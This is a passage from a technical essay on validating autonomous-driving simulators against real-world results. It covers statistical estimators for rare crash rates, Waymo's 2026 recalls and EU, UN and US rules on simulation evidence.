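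Agreement can also decline as tests get longer. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared open-loop scores with results from closed-loop simulations of different lengths. The correlation fell sharply once the simulation ran past the end of the planner's initial path.

### From common cases to rare ones

If a simulator matches reality in ordinary driving, developers can reasonably hope that it will also match reality in emergencies, provided the same mechanism operates in both. For example, a lidar that misses a dark object on a quiet street will probably miss it in an emergency too.

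*BridgeSim* gives some support to a similar hope about planners, that one which does well in ordinary traffic will also tend to do well in dangerous traffic. Zhao and colleagues tested six planners (three existing ones and a modified version of each) in ordinary simulated traffic and in simulated traffic designed to cause conflicts. The planners ranked in the same order by driving score in both, and in almost the same order by avoidance of at-fault collisions, with one neighbouring pair reversed. But both kinds of traffic ran in the same simulator, so the result does not show that the simulator is accurate in either.

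The model-car study shows the risk of relying on agreement in easy cases, because the simulated and real results matched perfectly on the easy course but not on the harder course in the same room. The simulated steering was also more accurate on right turns, where the turning radius was 14% too small, than on left turns, where it was 45% too small. Developers who had checked only right turns would have trusted the simulator too much.

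When failures are rare, simulated and real results also agree easily in ordinary driving. In the earlier invented example, one trip in 1,000 contains a conflict, and the assertive planner crashes in 20% of real conflicts but only 2% of simulated ones. If developers ran 500 paired trips, there would be about a 90% chance that neither the real nor the simulated trips included a crash, in which case the two sets would appear to agree perfectly. The developers would need about 15,000 real trips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

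If they could stage the conflicts instead, 14 conflicts would be enough. Track tests are therefore far more informative when they focus on dangerous situations, as those by Fremont and colleagues did. But the dummy and the simulated pedestrian in that study both followed a fixed schedule, so even a perfect match between them could not have shown how a real pedestrian would respond to the car.

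## Estimators that combine simulated and real results

Several statistical methods combine the few trustworthy results developers get from paired tests with the doubtful results from a simulator, which can produce as many as they want. Unlike an uncertainty penalty, these methods use real outcomes to correct the simulated score, so they can remove only errors that show up in those outcomes.

### The cost of real driving alone

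Developers could also ignore the simulator and count failures on the road. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. They used a US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the true rate is $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $m$ miles without a death is $e^{-\lambda m}$. Setting this to 5% gives

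$$m=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3.0}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Developers also change the software long before such a test could finish, and then have to argue that the earlier miles still count.

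### Reweighting recorded trips

*Importance sampling* estimates a planner's value from trips that somebody else drove. The probability of a trip is a product of two kinds of factors, the driver's action probabilities and the road's transition probabilities. Both drivers face the same road, so the transition probabilities cancel when we divide the trip's probability under the new planner $\pi$ by its probability under the recorded drivers $\mu$. The ratio of action probabilities that remains is the trip's weight:

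$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=0}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t^{(i)}\mid s_t^{(i)})}{\mu(a_t^{(i)}\mid s_t^{(i)})}\right)G_i$$

where $G_i$ is the discounted total reward of trip $i$. The formula contains no transition model, so errors in a learned model cannot affect it.

The difficulty is the product. Suppose that at every step the recorded drivers choose between two actions with equal probability, while the planner chooses the first 60% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. After 80 steps, or eight seconds, a trip with equal numbers of both actions has a weight of

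$$1.2^{40}\times0.8^{40}\approx0.2$$

but a trip in which the driver took the first action every time has a weight of about two million. The weights still average 1, because a few enormous ones balance many small ones. The average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step, which makes it about 23 after 80 steps and 2,550 after 200. Ten thousand recorded trips are then worth roughly 430 trips by the planner itself for an eight-second test, and only about four for a 20-second test. This planner differs only slightly from the recorded drivers.

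If the recorded drivers never took an action, the recordings contain no outcomes of that action to reweight. Suppose every driver braked for the pedestrian at the van, while the planner keeps driving in 20% of such conflicts. Each recorded conflict then has a weight of 0.8, and keeping driving contributes nothing to the sum. With a reward of −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the missing 20% count as if they had all ended safely. Developers could tell from an average weight of 0.8 instead of 1 that the recordings lack some of the planner's actions, but not how often those actions would lead to a crash.

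The method also needs the probability that the recorded drivers would choose each action, which developers have to estimate when the drivers are human. Those estimates will be wrong if the drivers reacted to something the records omit, such as a pedestrian's gaze.

Importance sampling could in principle correct the simulator too, by weighting each simulated transition by the ratio of its real probability to its simulated probability. But the real probabilities are unknown. In *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026) also point out that if the simulator and the real world are both deterministic but produce different next states, the ratio is zero or infinite.

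### The doubly robust estimator

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from the learned model's prediction and uses reweighted recordings only to correct it. Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be the model's estimate of the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the planner, and let $\hat V(s)$ be the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the planner's actions. Working backwards from the end of a recorded trip, the estimator computes

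$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big(r_t+\gamma D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

and averages $D_0$ over trips. The bracket is the difference between what followed the action and what the model predicted. The large products of ratios now multiply the model's errors instead of the whole reward, so a good model greatly reduces the variance.

This removes all of the model's bias if the recorded drivers' action probabilities are correct and above zero for every action the planner might take, and if the developers fitted the model to other data. The average correction then equals the model's error, however bad the model is. The estimate is also right if the ratios are wrong but the model is exact, because the bracket then averages zero. The name refers to these two ways of getting a correct answer. If both the ratios and the model are wrong, some bias normally remains.

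Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 conflicts. Drivers carried on in 20 of them and crashed in four, and everyone who braked was safe. The planner carries on 20% of the time, and the model gives carrying on a crash probability of 2%. With a reward of −1 for a crash, the model's value for the planner is $-0.2\times0.02=-0.004$. Each of the 20 recordings has a weight of $0.20/0.02=10$, so the correction is

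$$\frac{10}{1000}\big(4\times(-0.98)+16\times0.02\big)=-0.036$$

The total is −0.04, which matches the 20% crash rate in the recordings. But the correction came entirely from four crashes. If none of the 1,000 drivers had carried on, the correction would have been zero and the estimate would have stayed at −0.004.

### Paired runs as control variates

Developers do not need ratios of action probabilities if the tested planner has itself driven on real roads. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the planner as a black box and uses *control variates*, a classical method that uses a related quantity to make an estimate more precise.

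Suppose a car completes $n$ real runs and the average result is $\bar F$. The developers simulate the same $n$ situations, which gives each real run a simulated twin, and the twins average $\bar G_{\text{twins}}$. They also simulate $k$ further situations of the same kind, with average $\bar G_{\text{large}}$. If the twins look easier than the larger sample, the real runs probably happened to fall on easy situations, and the real average needs adjusting:

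$$\hat m=\bar F+\beta\,\big(\bar G_{\text{large}}-\bar G_{\text{twins}}\big)$$

The simulator may be badly biased, but the bias is the same on average in both simulated samples and cancels in the difference. So for any fixed $\beta$, the estimate is right on average. (Choosing $\beta$ from the same runs introduces a small bias.)

The variance depends on how closely the simulated results follow the real ones. For independent runs it is

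$$\frac1n\Big(\mathrm{Var}(F)-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)\Big)+\frac{\beta^2}{k}\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives the best choice, $\beta=\frac{k}{k+n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)/\mathrm{Var}(G)$, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, but a correlation of 0.3 removes only 9%.

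Luo and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, tested the method on real driving logs and a simulator that reconstructs the logged scenes, with the same policy driving in both. At junctions, they had 138 pairs of real and simulated runs, plus 781 more simulated runs. The control variate lowered the variance of the estimated average nearest distance to another vehicle by 82.9%. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 real runs to reach the same precision. Across two measures and two kinds of road, the variance reductions ranged from 69.5% to 82.9%.

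These results concern the nearest distance to other vehicles and the average deviation from the lane centre. Every run produces a value for both, and a simulator that rebuilds a recorded scene starts with the other vehicles in the right places, which probably helps explain why the correlations exceeded 0.9. Neither measure is a crash frequency, and the average nearest distance could stay the same even if the number of rare runs in which it falls to zero doubled. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and may miss safety concerns in the tail of the distribution.

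Correlations for crashes are likely to be much lower. If a simulator reproduces a share $R$ of real crashes and produces no false ones, the correlation between real and simulated crashes is about $\sqrt R$ when crashes are rare. In the invented example of the assertive planner, the simulator produces a tenth as many crashes as occur in reality. Even if each simulated crash matched a real one, the correlation would be about 0.32, and the variance would fall by at most 10%. False crashes lower the correlation even more. The Wisconsin group's retrained video model reproduced 86% of real crashes but also showed crashes in 8% of the scenes that had none. If one scene in 1,000 ended in a crash, those rates would give a correlation of about 0.09, and the variance would fall by less than 1%.

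The method also assumes that the paired runs and the additional simulations come from the same mix of situations. Luo and colleagues note that data collection often favours interesting or dangerous scenes. If the additional simulations contained more of these scenes than the paired runs, the simulator's bias would no longer cancel out.

Hemo and colleagues apply control variates to a real and a simulated world that differ only in their transition models. They prove that a transition error affects the variance of each learning step but does not bias it, as long as the method uses the correct ratios between how often the planner reaches each state and action in the two worlds. In one test, both worlds were physics simulations of a humanoid robot, with different gravity, and one stood in for the real world. With very little data from that stand-in, mixing both kinds of data gave the smallest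 error in the value estimates. Beyond about 2,000 samples from the stand-in, control variates did better and kept improving, while the mixture stopped improving because of its bias.

But their method has to restart the simulator from each real state, and they say it does not directly apply when part of the state is hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a van.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* comes from statistics, where researchers use it to combine a few careful measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning model. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots, with simulated results as the predictions. In its simplest form, with $n$ paired and $N$ additional simulated runs, the estimate is

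$$\hat m=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f_i\big)$$

where $Y$ is a real score and $f$ a simulated one. The second term, the *rectifier*, is the simulator's average error on the paired runs. Rearranging the terms gives the control-variate formula with $\beta=1$. With this fixed $\beta$, a poor simulator can make the estimate less precise than the real runs alone. Simulation helps only if the differences $Y-f$ vary less than the real scores do.

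The researchers tested two policies that controlled a robot arm in pick-and-place tasks. They scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for success and used 60 paired results at a time. One policy had learned to pick up a single tomato, and they tested it on about 120 objects. The other was $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot model they had trained further on seven objects. The table compares their results with those from *Sim2Val*, which also includes a test of a four-legged robot.

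| Test | Paired results | Correlation | Benefit from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, nearest distance at junctions | 138 | above 0.9 | 82.9% less variance |
| Robot arm, single-object policy | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% of real trials saved |
| Robot arm, $\pi_0$, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% of real trials saved |
| Robot arm, $\pi_0$, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | none |
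| Four-legged robot, speed error | 200 | 0.07 | 0.3% less variance |

The two tests of $\pi_0$ differ only in whether they include one starting position where the robot often failed. This position was harder than the others in both the simulator and the real trials, and that agreement seems to account for most of the correlation. Among the easier positions, the simulator could not predict which attempts would fail. A driving simulator may similarly rate a blind junction as more dangerous than an empty motorway but fail to predict which approaches to the junction will end in a crash.

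When simulated and real results are weakly correlated, developers can train a second model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the test conditions. For the four-legged robot, this raised the correlation with real results from 0.07 to about 0.62. But training used a quarter of the paired runs, and the estimate's variance was only about 6% lower than with all the real runs and no simulation.

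Badithela and colleagues' confidence intervals hold for any number of runs if the runs are independent and the scores have known limits. The control-variate intervals rely on a variance estimated from the sample, and that estimate may be too low. In the researchers' test between two simulators, where a large held-out sample gave the approximate true average, the control-variate intervals could miss that average more often as the researchers added simulated runs.

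### When the paired runs contain no crash

In the invented example, the assertive planner really crashes once in 5,000 trips, but only once in 50,000 in the model. Suppose the developers make a million simulated trips in addition to 500 paired ones, which will probably contain no crash, real or simulated. Without a crash, every difference $Y_i-f_i$ is zero, so the rectifier is zero too, and the corrected estimate is the simulator's uncorrected one:

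$$\hat m=\frac{20}{1{,}000{,}000}+0=\frac{1}{50{,}000}$$

If the developers estimate the rectifier's uncertainty from these 500 differences, they also get zero. Their 95% interval would run from about one to three crashes per 100,000 trips, while the true rate is 20. Choosing $\beta$ from the data does not help, because the simulated twins do not vary, so the formula for $\beta$ divides zero by zero.

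In about 9% of cases, the paired trips would include exactly one real crash. The rectifier would then usually be $1/500$, and the estimate would be about ten times the true rate. So the estimator would be badly wrong in almost every repetition of the study, even though its average over many repetitions would be correct, as expected from the theory.

An interval of the kind that Badithela and colleagues use would allow for crashes the sample happened to miss, but it would be very wide. With no crashes in $n$ trips, the upper limit is about $3/n$, so 500 trips without a crash would give an upper limit of about 0.6%, or 30 times the true crash rate.

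Staged conflicts on a track would provide data for the correction. In 100 of them, the assertive planner would crash about 20 times on the track and about twice in simulation. This is a form of importance sampling in the physical world. To get a crash rate per trip, the developers must multiply the result by the real frequency of such conflicts, so if their estimate of that frequency is wrong by a factor of two, the crash rate will be wrong by the same factor.

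### Weighting real tests by simulated bets

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use the simulator only to decide how much each real test should count. Before each test, an algorithm consults a collection of simulators and bets on whether the result will be above or below the current estimate. The bet $b_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the simulators predict a bigger difference or are less uncertain. After $n$ tests with results $y_t$, the estimate is the weighted average

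$$\hat m=\frac{\sum_t b_t\,y_t}{\sum_t b_t}$$

If all the bets are equal, this is the ordinary average. The method requires only that the simulators' predictions carry useful information. The simulators do not have to resemble reality, since their results never enter the sum.

According to Mahboob and colleagues, the weighted average has a smaller expected squared error than the ordinary one exactly when

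$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}-\sum_t w_t^2\sigma_t^2\;>\;\Big[\sum_t w_t\,\delta(w_t)\Big]^2$$

Here $w_t$ is the test's share of all the bets, $\sigma^2$ is the overall variance of a test result, $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance given that share, and $\delta(w_t)$ is the average difference between results with that share and the true mean. The condition requires the variance saved to exceed the squared bias that unequal weights introduce. If all the tests are equally variable, equal weights already give the lowest variance, so the condition cannot hold. The algorithm places each bet before it draws the test conditions, and the tests are independent draws from one distribution, so it is not obvious why some results would be more predictable than others.

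The algorithm also keeps an imaginary stake, which grows when its bets succeed. If the simulators have no predictive advantage, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ending at 20 times its initial size or more. Growth is therefore evidence that the simulators are informative, but the researchers caution that this growth does not give the probability that the weighted average is better.

In the physical experiment, a robot arm moved a bucket, and the researchers measured its distance from the target. The "simulators" were artificial probability distributions that did not simulate the robot, yet most collections of them improved on the ordinary average. A deliberately skewed collection did not help. The evidence is limited because the researchers took their 30-trial samples from overlapping stretches of the same 119 trials that set the reference value. The best-performing version also used the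 true mean to set its bets, which is unknown in practice.

None of the experiments involve driving or rare failures. If 500 real trips contain no crash, every result is zero, and so is any weighted average of them.

### Reaching rare events faster in simulation

Importance sampling works much better inside a simulator, where developers know every probability because they chose or trained the model. They can make dangerous behaviour more frequent and reduce the weight of each result to compensate:

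$$\hat p_{\text{crash}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1_{\text{crash}}(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is a complete simulated run, $\mathbb 1_{\text{crash}}$ is 1 if it ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the run's normal probability in the simulator, and $q$ is its probability after the change.

With the assertive planner, ordinary simulation would take about five million trips to produce 100 crashes. If the developers put a conflict in every trip, 5,000 trips are enough. Each crash then has a weight of $1/1000$, and the estimate is

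$$\frac{100}{5000}\times\frac{1}{1000}=\frac{1}{50{,}000}$$

with the same relative standard error of about 10%. The developers have reached the simulator's answer a thousand times faster, but the real crash rate is still one in 5,000. The weights restore the frequencies in the model, and nothing in the formula refers to the road.

Long runs bring back the problem of exploding products. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, simulate a 20-second overtaking manoeuvre with seven variables at each of 201 time steps, more than 1,400 in total. They therefore change the other drivers' behaviour only at a few critical moments and leave it natural the rest of the time, so that most of the ratios equal 1. They then reduce the remaining variance with control variates from simplified models of the tested vehicle,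 which they say makes the evaluation about another ten times faster. All of their tests take place in simulation.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) report in *TeraSim* that changing the frequency of dangerous events in this way makes crash-rate estimation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They ran about 6,000 simulated tests of Autoware's planning module and estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. They do not compare this rate with Autoware's crash rate on real roads, and calibration to human crash statistics cannot replace that comparison.

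Accelerated tests can misestimate even the simulator's own crash rate. Developers choose which events to make more frequent by roughly predicting where the tested vehicle will fail, usually with a simplified substitute for that vehicle. The estimate is unbiased only if $q$ is above zero for every run that could end in a crash. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), Yang, Bai and colleagues used a substitute that drove more conservatively than the tested vehicle. The accelerated estimate did not converge to the crash rate from ordinary simulation, apparently because the altered tests left out situations that were dangerous only for the less cautious vehicle.

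Combining three substitutes with different driving styles fixed this. For three tested vehicles, the combination needed 27 to 36 times fewer tests than ordinary simulation, and 43 to 46 times fewer after the researchers adjusted the combination to each vehicle. However, one of the substitutes was identical to one of the tested vehicles.

A simulator with a speed-up of 100,000 could match the statistical precision of 275 million miles in 2,750 miles, but the 275 million miles would also be simulated.

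## Public-road records and the rules for accepting simulated tests

On public roads, an automated vehicle meets rare situations as often as they occur, including some that nobody thought to simulate. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). At that rate, a situation that arises once in a million trips occurs about every two weeks, while a test set of 10,000 randomly chosen trips has a 1% chance of containing it. Road records also show how people respond to the automated vehicle, which recordings of human drivers cannot show.

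However, a failure on the road does not by itself show an error in a transition model. Simulation affects a car's behaviour indirectly, when developers train the planner in it or use simulated results to decide whether to release new software. The model may have correctly predicted the failure and the developers released the software anyway, or they may never have simulated the situation. To find a simulator error, developers need paired road and simulated results for the same software.

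Waymo recalled its robotaxis twice in the first half of 2026, over flooded roads in May and over construction zones in June. Because Waymo owns all the cars, it could carry out both recalls by changing their software or restricting where they drive.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". WSOC-TV reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, where Salado Creek swept the car away and crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo car had got stuck in high water in the same city on 4 April. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

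The car detected the water, so its perception worked at least in part. But Waymo does not give the depth the software estimated. The software may have badly underestimated the depth, or estimated it well and then made a poor decision.

Waymo describes the defect as a failure to stop, which suggests a planning error. Suppose the software gives the water a probability $q$ of being too deep, entering deep water costs $L$ points, and stopping on a fast road costs $c$ points because another car might hit it from behind. The car should stop when

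$$qL>c$$

If $L$ is 1,000 and $c$ is 20, it should stop whenever $q$ is above 2%. A simulator that models a flood as an ordinary wet road, with less grip but no current, might give an $L$ of 50. The threshold would then be 40%, and a planner trained in that simulator would slow down and drive on when $q$ was 10%. This transition error would cause a real failure, but an engineer could produce the same behaviour without any simulator by setting the threshold to 40% by hand.

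Waymo did not mention simulation in the filing and left the cause field blank. It had announced the Waymo World Model about two months before the flood, but nothing in the filing connects the model to the flood.

The first remedy does not help to identify the cause either. Waymo added weather restrictions and changed its maps to keep cars away from roads that might flood, so if the incidents stopped, it could be because the cars no longer encountered deep water. NHTSA (2026) told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development. A better depth estimate would suggest a fault in perception, and a new stopping rule would suggest one in planning, but better simulation might have caught either fault.

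### Closed freeway lanes

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo lists 13 events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May.

Waymo states that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs, which suggests a perception error. It attributes the Bay Area events to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. A car might, for example, have recognised the cones and still steered between them to get away from a slow vehicle, or it might not have understood that the cones closed the lane. Waymo again left the field for the cause blank.

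The 13 events are also not independent tests. If all seven Bay Area cars met the same closure, one unusual arrangement of cones could explain more than half of the events. Waymo does not report how many construction zones its cars handled correctly, so the filing gives no failure rate to compare with a simulated one.

Waymo could narrow down the cause with its sensor recordings. Engineers could give the planner the true positions of the cones, much as Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed lidar detection in their model car. If the planner still entered the lane, its priorities would be at fault. The engineers could then run the original software in the simulator from the same starting point. If the simulated car stayed out of the lane, there would be an error in the simulator's sensor data or in how it moved the vehicles.

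The remedy changed several things at once, so its results could not distinguish between the causes. By 29 June, all of Waymo's driverless cars had software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures.

The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles in November, and *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, from the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, summarises the filings. Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did so on 9 November, after Waymo had tightened its operating limits. There were no collisions or injuries. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's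 driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November.

The June changes therefore did not fully solve the problem, but they may have reduced it. There were 13 listed events over about 40 days in spring and 11 over about 40 days in autumn. Without the number of freeway miles or closures in each period, nobody can tell whether the failure rate changed.

More detail is available about the cause of the other November recall. According to Tiền Phong, a Waymo car stopped correctly in May when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and when the junction cleared, the car drove on and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not keep following the signal while the officer was out of sight. The officer's instruction was still part of the state but no longer in the observation. A simulator in which officers are always visible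 could not reveal this fault, though it is unknown whether Waymo's simulator had that limitation.

Road records can also show whether a fix worked. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, from December 2025, Waymo lists 12 citations for illegally passing stopped school buses and states that it had updated all affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. If Waymo had published a simulated violation rate for the updated software, comparing it with these records could have tested the simulator as well as the fix.

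### What would have happened without the safety driver

After the California ban, Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist takes over just before the car reaches a closed lane, the recording shows only what the specialist did next, so developers have to continue the scene in simulation to find out whether the software would have entered the lane. Nobody can check the simulated result directly, because the software was no longer driving. Nor can anyone directly check Waymo's claim that an attentive human would have hit the girl in Santa Monica at about 14 mph.

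Replaying what other road users did after the takeover does not solve this. A pedestrian who kept walking may have done so because the specialist was braking.

Developers could instead test the simulator on conflicts in which nobody took over, because those have real outcomes, but this can overstate its accuracy because safety drivers do not take over at random. Suppose 1,000 conflicts include 100 dangerous ones and 900 mild ones, and drivers take over in 90% of the dangerous conflicts and 10% of the mild ones. The 820 conflicts without a takeover would include only 10 dangerous ones, while the 180 with a takeover would include 90. A simulator that was right about every mild conflict and wrong about every dangerous one would be right in 98.8% of the conflicts used to test it, but in only 50% of the takeover conflicts, where developers need it.

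Comparing rates across many trips is more practical. Before removing the safety drivers, a developer could simulate every takeover near a construction zone and publish how often the car would have entered a closed lane. The first months of driverless operation would then provide a real rate for the same software on the same roads. The developer would have to make the prediction before seeing the road results; otherwise it could adjust the simulator to match them. Waymo's flood and construction filings contain no simulated outcomes, so they do not allow even this comparison.

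### What the EU requires of a simulator

In the EU, an approval authority must approve an automated driving system before the manufacturer can sell vehicles that use it. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 allows simulation as evidence for this decision, but not as the only evidence. The authority must also carry out or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road.

These tests include roadworks marked by signs and cones if the vehicle's declared operating conditions include them. The vehicle has to pass with nothing ahead of it, with a car ahead and with a motorcycle ahead. Three successful runs are weak evidence because, if they were independent and equally difficult, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 63%, at 95% confidence. The listed tests don't include flooded roads, but the authority can add any situation within the declared operating conditions.

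A separate part of the regulation, on simulator credibility, requires manufacturers to document what the simulator is for, what it assumes, where its data came from and how they trained the people who use it. They must also keep every version that produced evidence for approval. The regulation defines a test with recorded traffic as open-loop because the other road users do not react to the vehicle's actions, so log replay does not count as closed-loop testing.

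*Verification* checks whether the software correctly implements the model. The manufacturer has to estimate numerical errors, search a wide range of inputs for unrealistic behaviour and identify the parameters that affect the results most. Engineers can compare a hand-written model's program with its equations. They can also confirm that the computer runs a learned traffic model's network correctly, but they have no equation for how a pedestrian should react.

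*Validation* compares the simulator with the real world. The manufacturer chooses the measures, such as detection rate, speed over time or time to collision, and sets the acceptable difference. It must justify that difference for the purpose of the test, but the regulation gives no numerical limits. The manufacturer can validate the vehicle, sensor and environment models separately or together. The authority reviews the results and may run its own physical tests.

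Validating each part of a simulator separately could miss errors that appear only when the parts interact. A camera model might accurately reproduce real images of pedestrians, and a traffic model might match how pedestrians usually walk, but neither result would show whether the planner detects a pedestrian in time when she reacts unusually to the car.

The manufacturer must also estimate how uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure affects the final result. For example, a simulated crash rate may be the product of how often conflicts occur and the share of conflicts that end in a crash. If the first estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and the second by a factor of five, the crash rate could be wrong by a factor of ten. The manufacturer may have to add a larger safety margin when the uncertainty is larger. The regulation also calls for manufacturers to try to separate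 randomness from lack of knowledge, and suggests comparing different kinds of model.

The regulation has no separate procedure for scenarios that nobody can reproduce physically. It expects verification to provide assurance that the simulator will behave realistically on inputs that nobody can test, and it requires enough validation scenarios to show that the simulator performs the same way outside them. This is difficult to establish for rare situations, because agreement in easy cases may not carry over to harder ones, as in Lambertenghi and colleagues' model-car tests.

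After approval, manufacturers have to report safety problems on the road. The most serious category covers only collisions that cause an injury needing medical help, sufficiently serious damage or an airbag deployment. If a car drove through a construction zone and narrowly missed a worker, the event would not qualify. It could still count as a non-critical occurrence, a category that includes faults and emergency manoeuvres that may have affected safety.

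The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but left the requirements for simulators unchanged. Driverless vehicles had been limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year. The amendment begins to lift this limit for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h, and adds safety requirements and tests for them.

### The UN rules and the US approach

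The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted Regulation 185 on automated driving at its session of 22–26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks such rules. In March, the co-chair of the group that drafted it explained that the draft depends less on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria than on safety management, monitoring after approval and a *safety case* (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

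This approach suits rare situations better than a fixed list of tests, because a manufacturer has to explain why the vehicle is safe in conditions that no test included. But it makes approval depend heavily on how critically the authority examines the explanation. A manufacturer could present a precise simulated crash rate based on a traffic model that had no data on the planner's most dangerous actions, and the authority would have to notice that the data was missing.

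A companion proposal for a global technical regulation calls for virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The UN is also preparing guidance for both sets of rules. The draft covers ways to assess the credibility of simulators but introduces no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It can therefore help authorities interpret the rules but cannot add a validation threshold to them. The drafters planned to submit a revised version to a meeting in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

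In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects after the vehicles are on the road. In its recalls, for example, Waymo reported each defect and its remedy, but the published filings contain no evidence about any simulator it may have used to develop or test the software.

States can impose their own conditions. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) describes the rules that the state approved on 28 April 2026. The manufacturer of a light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for deployment. It must also submit a safety case for the vehicles' hardware, software and operation.

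Those miles can reveal common faults but not rare ones. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a particular kind of failure, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 17,000 miles, at 95% confidence. The safety case therefore has to supply most of the evidence on rare situations, and much of that evidence is likely to come from simulation.

California can also withdraw permission when the road record contradicts the manufacturer's claims. Before Waymo can return to the state's freeways, the DMV wants evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, CBS News reports. Simulated tests could help, because Waymo can vary the positions of cones, workers and police cars far more cheaply than on a track. The tests should include the closures that its cars entered in the autumn. The simulator should first reproduce those failures with the old software,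 because otherwise a good result with the new software would be little evidence that the problem is fixed.

### Applying the rules to a simulated child

Suppose a manufacturer seeks EU approval for a planner that sometimes keeps going when a child steps out from behind a van. The manufacturer uses a learned traffic model to predict whether the child will stop, step back or walk into the car's path. A track test with a dummy cannot show whether those predictions match how a real child would behave.

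The first difficulty is that the regulation requires validation data to cover the functions the simulator is supposed to reproduce but does not define how specifically those functions must be described. If the function is "a child's response to a car that does not brake", the manufacturer has no validation data, and the authority should not accept the model for this purpose. If the function is "pedestrians crossing the road", the manufacturer can present thousands of ordinary crossings. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on how the authority reads the requirement.

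Verification would not show whether the model gives the right probability of the child walking into the car's path. The manufacturer could simulate a million variations and show that she never passes through the van or runs impossibly fast, but a model would pass these checks whether that probability was 1% or 40%.

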